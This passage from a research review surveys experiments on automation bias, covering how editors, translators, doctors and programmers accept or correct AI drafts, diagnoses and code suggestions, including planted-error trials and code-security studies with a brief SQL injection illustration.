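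These labels are matters of interpretation, so a label that moves towards the model's is not necessarily wrong. But using the reviewed labels as an answer key can inflate the model's score. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and superfluous labels. It scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The model was the same in both comparisons, but the second group had adopted some of its judgements.

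Failing to notice errors does not explain the shift well on its own. An editor who overlooks an error in a draft leaves it in, but in two versions of this task the suggestions were only a line of text under the excerpt. Workers had to select every label themselves, so they would not have entered a suggestion they overlooked. (Some tools make people write a correction for each suggestion they reject, so accepting takes less effort.) Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

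The workers might still have copied the suggested list without reading the excerpt. Schroeder and colleagues included test questions to check basic understanding, and the failure rate, 11.6% overall, did not change significantly when workers had suggestions. Workers also spent longer on each excerpt with suggestions (66 to 91 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), partly because they had to rate the suggestions. These results make blind copying less likely, but each worker got only two test questions, which the researchers had picked because nearly everyone agreed on the answers. A worker could pass both and still accept doubtful suggestions with little thought.

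### Better and worse drafts of the same video

Do and colleagues varied the quality of the drafts in their audio-description experiment. Each of the 30 beginners described five videos of about two minutes, one from scratch, two from poorer drafts and two from better ones. GPT-4o wrote the poorer drafts with only the instruction "describe the scene". For the better ones, it also received professional guidelines, the soundtrack transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes, and a further step shortened the text to fit the pauses in speech. For a lesson on neurons, the poorer draft had 63 separate descriptions and the better one had 12.

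People took about 31 minutes to edit a poorer draft and 14 to edit a better one. Most of the extra work was tidying. Editors made 664 deletions from the poorer drafts, and Do and colleagues classified 83% as removing something a neighbouring description already covered. Only 19 removed a description because it was false, all in the origami video. None of the 55 deletions from the better drafts were made for that reason. Editors also corrected some facts by rewriting, but many changes to a poor draft are weak evidence that anyone checked it against the video.

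Editors changed little in the better drafts. On an index that combines wording, timing and delivery, 93% of the finished descriptions came from the AI, compared with 67% for the poorer drafts. The errors they left in included the wrong angle in the origami video and the misplaced circle in the neuron lesson. Editors were about as likely to keep correct sentences, so the wrong ones seem to have looked no different to them. For example, all 14 people who edited the better draft of the *Tangled* clip kept "Rapunzel wedges a green chair against the door handle".

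Editing also added faults. Besides the ketchup, editors gave characters thoughts that the picture does not show, such as "afraid that he may wake up at any moment". Traditional guidelines discourage this, although some researchers now think such interpretation can help blind viewers. The software caused another fault. Whenever someone changed a description's text, the program set the video to pause while the description played. In 13 cases the new text would have fitted without a pause, but the editor left the setting as it was. The AI's draft did not contain these pauses and the editors did not intend them, but they count as human-introduced under the definitions used here.

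The editors were beginners recruited on a university campus, and at most about 15 people saw any one draft. The counts for single errors are therefore closer to case studies than to estimates of a general rate.

### Counting errors in edited translations

Translation studies offer larger counts because researchers can compare the original, the machine translation and the edited version sentence by sentence. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, did this for 24 French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. Specialists in the field edited one set of copies, often from their own papers, and a group of translators, linguists and translation students edited another. The first row of the table is the sum of the three below it.

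| | Specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translations | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left as they were | 68 | 131 |
| New errors in passages that were correct | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the edited translations | 131 | 190 |

The survival rate is 28% for the specialists and 46% for the translators. Some of the passages that were "changed, but still wrong" may contain a new mistake in place of the old one. If all of them do, the rates fall to 19% and 37%. Either way, most of the surviving errors were in unedited passages. Specialists succeeded in 89% of their attempts to repair an error, and translators in 85%.

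Differences between the groups complicate the comparison. An author knows what the abstract was supposed to mean, and translators learn to make only necessary changes. Minder and colleagues also point out that the translators may have lacked the technical knowledge to see some errors. The translators did introduce slightly fewer mistakes of their own.

In older results from Google, reported in *Beyond Human-Only*, professional editors reduced the number of major errors in German translations by 41.3% when the draft came from a mid-ranking system, but by only 4.3% when it came from GPT-4, the best system in that comparison. These are net figures, so the editors may have corrected more errors than this while introducing new ones. The edited GPT-4 translations were still better because they had started with fewer than half as many major errors.

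The same professionals also edited human translations. They changed 35% of the human passages and 68% of GPT-4's, although the human translations had more major errors. Their edits reduced the major errors in the human translations by just 2.7%, while a language model editing the same translations removed 27.8%, which means many of the errors were detectable. The Google researchers suspect that the editors overlooked mistakes in a familiar style and noticed machine phrasing more easily. In the experiment by Hazra and colleagues, people edited AI text less than human text, so the effect evidently depends on the kind of text and who edits it.

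### Did the editor miss the error or believe it?

An error can survive editing because the editor missed it, because the draft persuaded them it was true, or because they already believed it. Suppose a doctor sends an AI-drafted letter that wrongly says ibuprofen is fine with apixaban. The letter is the same whichever reason applies, but when a colleague points out the line, she will be horrified if she skimmed it and will defend it if the draft persuaded her.

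Researchers could separate these explanations with three measurements. Take 100 doctors who edit the draft, and suppose that 60 leave the ibuprofen advice in. The researchers then show them the sentence and ask directly whether it is right, and 25 of the 100 say yes. Finally, they put the same question to 100 similar doctors who never saw the draft, and 10 say yes. On these invented figures, about 10 of the 60 surviving errors reflect what doctors believed anyway, 15 a judgement that the draft shifted, and 35 a failure to notice:

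*Surviving errors = wrong anyway + judgement shifted + not noticed*

*60 = 10 + (25 − 10) + (60 − 25)*

The direct question also has to cover correct sentences, or doctors will guess that something is wrong. Even then, it may lead some doctors to reconsider and drop a belief they got from the draft, which would inflate the apparent share of unnoticed errors.

None of the experiments above took all three measurements. The physicians' simulation took only the first. Chen and colleagues know what each doctor wrote unaided, so they can show that the drafts changed the content of the replies, but they did not ask whether a doctor who left out "come in today" had decided against it or had not noticed it was missing. The labelling experiment is the best evidence here for a shift in judgement, because it had a control group and people had to act to accept a suggestion. But its questions had no clear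 right answer, and people may hold on to their own view more firmly when judging whether a drug is dangerous.

The best evidence on missed errors comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which planted 13 serious errors in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. One error deleted the negation from "no significant differences were found", and another replaced the name of one enzyme with that of another. Twenty-four professional translators then edited the texts, some with suspicious passages highlighted and some without. Those with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. The translators could see the English original beside the translation, and a professional who reads "no significant differences" is unlikely to accept the opposite as a fair translation. The translators without highlights therefore seem to have missed the additional errors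 rather than judged them acceptable.

But highlighting a passage also implies that it needs changing. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text when they had highlights, so some may have changed a planted error because it was marked, without working out what was wrong. Only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language. Most translators with highlights said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which suggests that asking editors what they overlook is not very useful.

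### Which errors survive

The table brings together the individual errors for which researchers counted the editors who failed to correct them.

| Error in the draft | Kind | Editors who did not correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Child's ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Missed urgency | 15 of 20 |
| Drug-name typo, old vaccine advice, missed signs of a clot | Wrong detail, wrong fact, missed urgency | 13 to 15 of 20 each |
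| Baking powder missing, better draft | Omission | 3 of 8 |
| Baking powder missing, poorer draft | Omission | 5 of 6 |
| Half a tablespoon of oil missing, poorer draft | Omission | 3 of 6 |
| Paper turned 45 degrees instead of 90 | Subtle detail | 12 of 13 |
| Circle around the wrong part of the neuron | Subtle detail | 13 of 15 (the other two reworded it) |

Omissions may be particularly difficult to identify, according to *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes. The table only partly supports this. The doctors did about as badly with a misspelt drug name and outdated advice as with the two missed emergencies. In the cooking video task, most people with a better draft restored the missing baking powder, which the video displayed in large letters, but almost nobody corrected the angle of the paper, an error visible in the draft.

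Whether editors catch an error may depend more on how easily they come across the contrary evidence than on whether the error is an omission. The baking powder appeared on the screen while editors were working, but to correct the angle they had to stop and judge a rotation. The ketoacidosis is harder to explain this way, because the child's symptoms were in the message the doctor was answering. The doctor had to combine those symptoms into a diagnosis while a plausible one was already on the page.

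Tone is the least studied of these. In the audio descriptions, beginners changed the tone freely, for instance turning "a hand places a potato ball into hot oil" into cooking instructions. In the translations, awkward style was among the five most frequent errors left after the specialists edited them, but not after the translators did. For replies to patients, the main risk is probably that a good tone makes the content seem more reliable than it is. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which health professionals rated replies by GPT-3.5, a much older model, as more empathetic and readable than doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy. In the physicians' simulation, 75% of the doctors called the drafts empathetic, including the draft that told a parent about stomach viruses.

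## Experiments with wrong AI advice in diagnosis and judgement

The damage from wrong advice is easier to count in a diagnosis than in an edited letter, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong as a whole, while a letter can keep one of the draft's errors and lose another. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

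| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. The more experienced radiologists did noticeably better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced group then rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies in clinical practice.

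Every image came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points and right ones raised it by 12.

A newer eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews does have an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time when the AI had flagged nothing. Missing these cancers is an error of omission, as in the flight-simulator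 experiment.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could choose whether to consult AI advice, whereas the radiologists always saw a suggestion. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and was later published in NEJM AI. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three patients. The other 22 could consult the recommendations without these errors.

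The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), explains the scoring. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against them, for their first choice and for sensible next steps. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the answers. The preprint gives these results:

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
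|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The advice on three of the six cases was the same for both groups. If scores on those cases did not fall, the whole loss came from the other three, averaging about 28 points per case. Doctors who read the flawed advice probably lost more, since the average includes those who never opened it.

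Both groups had ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference measures the harm from the planted errors, not the net effect of using AI. The trial doesn't show whether doctors given the flawed advice did better or worse than they would have without AI. If similar doctors would have scored 65% without AI, the advice helped even with errors in half the cases, but if they would have scored 80%, it hurt. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, addresses the net effect.

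Sánchez points out that every participant in the trial had received training, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done or whether the training helped. A follow-up trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, kept the planted errors and tested a warning display.

### Diagnoses changed for better and for worse

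Other researchers have studied the errors an AI makes naturally and counted changes in people's answers, both for better and for worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, gave six radiologists the written findings from 500 brain scans and asked for diagnoses. The radiologists first worked alone, then saw the same findings six weeks later with diagnoses and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025. Their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and their average reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds.

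The diagnosis changed in 128 of the 500 cases, 104 times from wrong to right and 24 times from right to wrong. Another 362 were right both times and 10 were wrong both times. The radiologists therefore corrected 91% of their wrong diagnoses and changed 6% of their right ones to wrong. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because a radiologist who reads the same findings six weeks apart won't always reach the same conclusion. No group reread the findings without AI help. Junior radiologists changed more diagnoses than senior ones (150 against 106) and gained more overall. The exception was bleeding around the brain, where the juniors were the main reason accuracy did not improve.

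In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected a smaller share of their wrong diagnoses, between 35.4% and 47.2% depending on the doctor. They too occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion.

An experiment on rare blood diseases is harder to interpret. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 doctors, from those just out of residency to consultant haematologists, and gave each five real cases. The doctors diagnosed each case first alone, then after seeing ten candidate diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. The list improved the less experienced doctors' answers enough that differences between experience levels were no longer detectable, but the specialists did not measurably improve.

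Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" when its list lacked the right diagnosis. With such a list, the odds that a doctor's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high (95% interval 6 to 5,868). They conclude that biased output often misleads doctors, but the ratio is weak evidence for this because the outcome includes doctors who stayed right as well as those who went from right to wrong. A high ratio is also almost guaranteed, since a doctor who starts out wrong has little chance of improving with a list that lacks the answer. Reading the model's reasoning did not help, and the ratio afterwards was 54.

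### Right and wrong suggestions in question answering

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open model, along with the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the answer and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

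The paper's counts can be rearranged by whether the AI was right:

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

Doctors changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them when the AI was wrong. The other six are puzzling, because the AI had apparently given the same right answer as the doctors. A larger number of errors, 61, came from doctors who started out wrong and did not adopt the AI's right answer. The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better on average by accepting all its answers.

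Still, they could often tell good advice from bad. They switched to right advice 64% of the time and abandoned a right answer 35% of the time when the advice was wrong. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, those two rates were nearly equal when the advice came without explanations.

When a source appeared to support a wrong AI answer, the doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI. They also adopted right advice more often when a source seemed to support it, 77% of the time instead of 34%. But the doctors judged the support themselves, and those already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the citations caused the doctors to switch.

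Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied teams of experienced quiz players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then settled on a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the researchers put the rate of missed correct suggestions at 3.9% and the rate of right answers given up for wrong suggestions at 1.7%. These rates are far below the doctors' 35%, but they were probably calculated over a much broader set of decisions. The 17 right answers that the doctors lost to wrong advice are only 2.3% of all their decisions.

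Unlike experiments with a single adviser, those with two can also show what happens when an AI agrees with a person who is wrong. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Some of the effect may come from the questions, since a wrong answer that both people and a model give is probably tempting.

Wrong suggestions do not always lower accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) picked questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence and showed online participants the model's two most likely answers. Participants who saw these answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people who answered alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. It had little room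 to fall because it was already low without help.

### Following a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the problems and the obvious wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

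In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8%. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm, because many of those people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Across both kinds of problem, people with the chatbot solved about 51%, slightly more than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time. They were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall measurably when the chatbot had been wrong on more problems.

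Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. The high follow rates fit that description but don't prove it, since someone can check an answer, miss the trick and accept it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but did not measurably change how well people distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In a third experiment, some participants could earn money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

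With the money and feedback, accuracy on problems with faulty chatbot answers rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but accuracy without the chatbot rose more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with working alone, using the faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points with the money and feedback, and 12 points without them. The unaided figures come from only one problem per person, so this increase in harm may be chance, but there is no visible sign that the harm shrank.

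### From experiments to practice

The share of wrong advice varies widely between these experiments. It was 30% for the last 40 mammograms, half for the doctors who received planted errors in Pakistan, about half for the reasoning problems and 12.5% for the dermatology questions. If *e* is this share, then:

*Change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice*

In the dermatology experiment, doctors' accuracy rose by 16.1 points where the AI was right and fell by 18.5 where it was wrong. The AI was right in 87.5% of cases, so the net gain was 0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5, or the 11.8 points that Chanda and colleagues report. If the doctors had reacted the same way to a worse model, the benefit would have disappeared once about 47% of its answers were wrong. By the same reasoning, the 14-point loss in the trial by Qazi and colleagues would shrink to about 1.4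 points if 5% of the recommendations were flawed instead of half.

But if people are less watchful when errors are rarer, an experiment with many errors could overstate the total damage but understate the damage from each one. Watchfulness also depends on finding out that the advice was wrong. In the quiz tournament, one AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A doctor may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

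The mammography experiment began with ten correct AI suggestions, which probably made the radiologists trust the system more. Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group without these suggestions, so how much they affected the results is unknown. Starting with a run of correct suggestions may be one of the more realistic parts of the design, because an AI system that is wrong in one case out of 20 gives, on average, 19 right answers between errors.

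Planted errors can also fall on different cases from the AI's natural errors. Working alone, the dermatology doctors got 52% of the answers right where the AI was wrong and 73% where it was right, so the AI tended to fail on questions that were hard for them too. Doctors have more accuracy to lose when an error is planted in an easy case, but they may also find it easier to spot.

Written cases also remove some of the ways doctors discover mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan could not examine the fictitious patients or wait for a test result that might contradict the AI. But they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no other patients waiting, so checking the AI's advice could have been harder or easier than in a clinic.

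Wrong advice can also reduce accuracy when people think it comes from a human. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

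## Experiments on the security of AI-assisted code

Code with a security flaw usually works, so trying out a program catches few of these flaws. A website that stores passwords unprotected still lets the right people log in, and its programmer may notice nothing until someone steals the passwords. In most of the experiments below, researchers measured the net effect of AI assistance by counting the flaws in programs that people wrote with and without it. They did not plant any flaws themselves.

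### Less secure code and more confidence

In the best-known experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people up to two hours for six short programming tasks (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023). Most were students, and 15% were professionals. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant running codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague and graded the answers to the other five.

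| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the groups were small. The second row compares one person in 33 with three in 14. In an analysis of all five tasks that adjusted for experience and security training, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

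On every task, participants who had the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure. Among those who submitted insecure encryption code, agreement with "I think I solved this task securely" averaged 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

Participants who wrote secure code with the assistant tended to trust it less. They also edited more and used the assistant's last output as their next prompt less often. Of their secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, but that figure is hard to interpret because most secure answers would have to differ if most suggestions were insecure. Programming skill may explain both these habits and the safer code.

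### From an insecure suggestion to an insecure answer

The database task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a table. Participant 1042 was an undergraduate who had two years of programming experience and had not taken a security course. Her first prompt did not mention databases and produced nothing useful. She then asked for a function that would add the two inputs to a table named "Students". The assistant returned code that builds the database command by joining pieces of text, and she copied it into her editor.

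Code of this kind looks roughly like this:

`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

For a student named Ann, aged 20, it produces `INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('Ann', 20)`, which works. But suppose someone enters the name as `Ann', 99) --`. The command becomes:

`INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('Ann', 99) --', 20)`

The quotation mark after "Ann" ends the name early, and the database ignores everything after the two dashes as a comment. The visitor has changed the command so that it sets their age to 99. On a real website, the same trick, known as *SQL injection*, can expose or delete other people's data. The safe method is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the values separately so that the database never treats a name as an instruction.

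Testing the function with ordinary names would not reveal the problem. Participant 1008, who had been programming for 44 years, tested his answer to the message-signing task. He read the assistant's code, added a missing line that loads a library, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed. His tests checked that the code worked, but it was still insecure, and he had not recognised that error.

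Perry and colleagues watched the screen recordings to find out where mistakes came from. On the database task, 30% of the people with the assistant made an injection error that involved it, and 6% made one that didn't. An error counted as involving the assistant even if the participant or a web page also contributed to it.

The comparison with the control group is less certain. The paper's text gives the control group's share of injection errors as 7% and describes the difference as significant, but the results table gives 21%, which would make the difference not significant.

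### A smaller effect in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found no such harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite it. Half the students saw autocomplete suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful model than the one Perry and colleagues used. Three of the researchers read every submission without knowing which students had seen suggestions.

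Sandoval and colleagues used a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the data rule out an increase larger than a limit set in advance. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Their limit was a 10% increase in severe flaws per line of code. The data ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

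The result also depends on whether severe flaws are counted per line, per function, or in total. Students with suggestions had fewer per line, but they wrote more lines. They had about 6% to 8% more per function, depending on whether one uses the paper's totals or the sums of its rows. They also finished more functions, so their programs contained about 450 severe flaws in total, compared with about 300 for the other group. Someone deciding which code to release might care about the rate per function, while someone defending the finished program against attack would care about the total.

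The software recorded every suggestion, so Sandoval and colleagues could trace the source of the 564 flaws of all kinds in the assisted students' code. They attributed 63% to the students and 36% to accepted suggestions (16% used word for word and 20% with changes). The students had written 60% of the code themselves, so their own code and the model's had flaws at about the same rate.

The researchers tracked one type of flaw over time, in which the program stores the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name. If the program later reuses that memory, the shopping list points to whatever is there now. The flaw was in 24 students' final files. It had first appeared in an AI suggestion for 17 of them and in the student's own code for the other seven.

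Those 24 students received 230 suggestions containing the flaw and accepted 53. They may have rejected the rest without recognising the flaw, since the assistant offered a completion whenever they paused and they could reject it by typing on. The model could also repeat a student's own mistake, because it continues the code it is given. One student wrote the flaw first, then received 11 suggestions that repeated it and accepted three.

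### Experiments with newer models

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelance developers to write part of a small website in Python, with registration, login and a list of links that users can edit. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, one used the paid version and one used no AI. The researchers instructed everyone to pay attention to security, and gave each of the 138 working programs a point for each of five flaws it avoided.

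| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| User input can run as code in a browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Other websites can forge a user's requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

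The differences in score were not significant (p = 0.077). Jost and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, but the differences they found were smaller. The comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came closest to significance, at p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons. This result is better read as a weak hint that Gemini helped than as evidence of no effect.

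Programming experience did have a significant effect. For each additional standard deviation of experience, or about five years, the odds of avoiding a flaw rose by 23% according to the paper's table and 43% according to its text. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace experience. That is plausible, but they did not test whether experience mattered less for people who had Gemini.

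*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, on *security interfaces*, the ready-made components that programmers use for jobs such as encrypting a connection. Forty-four professional developers each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account through Google's authorisation system.

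With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail code to work, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in an average of 62 minutes without it. But none of the programs for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

For the encrypted connection, 18 of the 22 programs written with Copilot allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version, compared with 19 of the 22 written without it. None of the 44 programs checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different server could have intercepted the connection.

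### Do developers ask for secure code?

Mousavi and colleagues told the 44 developers that they would assess security, but only seven mentioned it to Copilot, and five of those copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected that error when asked to double-check. The other developer asked for a security review, received several recommendations and finished without following them.

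The researchers then reopened 38 of the conversations and themselves asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It fixed the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and the missing server check in 42%. For the Gmail task, it did not mention several of the flaws that every program had. A developer who asked for a review and saw some problems fixed could easily have concluded that the rest of the code was safe.

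The developers' confidence was misplaced both with and without AI. They called their own solution insecure for three of the 44 programs written with Copilot and eight of the 44 written without it. This difference is in the same direction as the confidence gap that Perry and colleagues found, but it was not significant.

A small study with a newer model suggests that knowing about security is not enough to make people ask for it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included a security requirement in the first prompt, although they had just discussed the subject. (One passage in the paper gives the number who left it out as 12 of 14.) The task descriptions did not mention security either.

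Only two of the 14 participants caught a flaw that the task had not pointed out. One was checking code that lets users update their profiles and noticed that the code took the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and Gemini's answer included a type of attack he had not considered.

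Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The sessions fit that account, but the study did not compare them with sessions in which the same developers worked without AI. One participant who was satisfied with the output said he would not have accepted it in his job.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions, three of which used a version of ChatGPT manipulated to give consistently bad advice. According to Bappy and colleagues, the developers often trusted insecure suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords that attackers can crack quickly, and did not check them properly. Prompts about security reduced the use of insecure code.

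A follow-up study, *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that developers with AI assistants put convenience ahead of security unless they were explicitly told to make the code secure.

### Why the results differ

Better models could explain the more favourable recent results, but they can't explain why the two early experiments differed, because Perry and colleagues used the stronger model and found more harm.

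The task explains more of that contrast. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one task in C either, partly because the assistant kept answering in other languages and nobody copied its output directly. In the Gemini experiment, AI users' code stored passwords more safely but was just as vulnerable to forged requests, so the conclusion about Gemini would have depended on which problem was tested alone. Jost and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Copilot users wrote more secure code for a complex problem but not for an easier one.

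Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, ran five OpenAI models on 13 exercises, 60 times each. The exercise was a better predictor of whether the code was correct than the model was. The types of security flaw also clustered by exercise, although there were too few flaws for firm conclusions.

They also argue that a fair comparison requires identical instructions. Each experiment above gave its groups the same task, but the wording differed between experiments. Jost and colleagues told people that security mattered, as did Mousavi and colleagues, while Bappy and colleagues deliberately didn't mention it. Reminding everyone about security may reduce the size of the problem an experiment measures.

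Participants also used the assistants differently across experiments. The students in *Lost at C* accepted or ignored short completions over two weeks. Participants in the Stanford experiment had two hours in total and could request a whole answer and paste it in. Neither student sample provides much evidence about experienced professionals, and the freelancers in the newer experiments may work differently from company employees.

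Scoring programs only as "fully secure" or "not fully secure" can also hide differences between conditions. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, no program was fully secure, whether or not the developer used Copilot, but counting individual flaws showed small differences. For example, two developers without Copilot sent authorisation data over an unencrypted connection.

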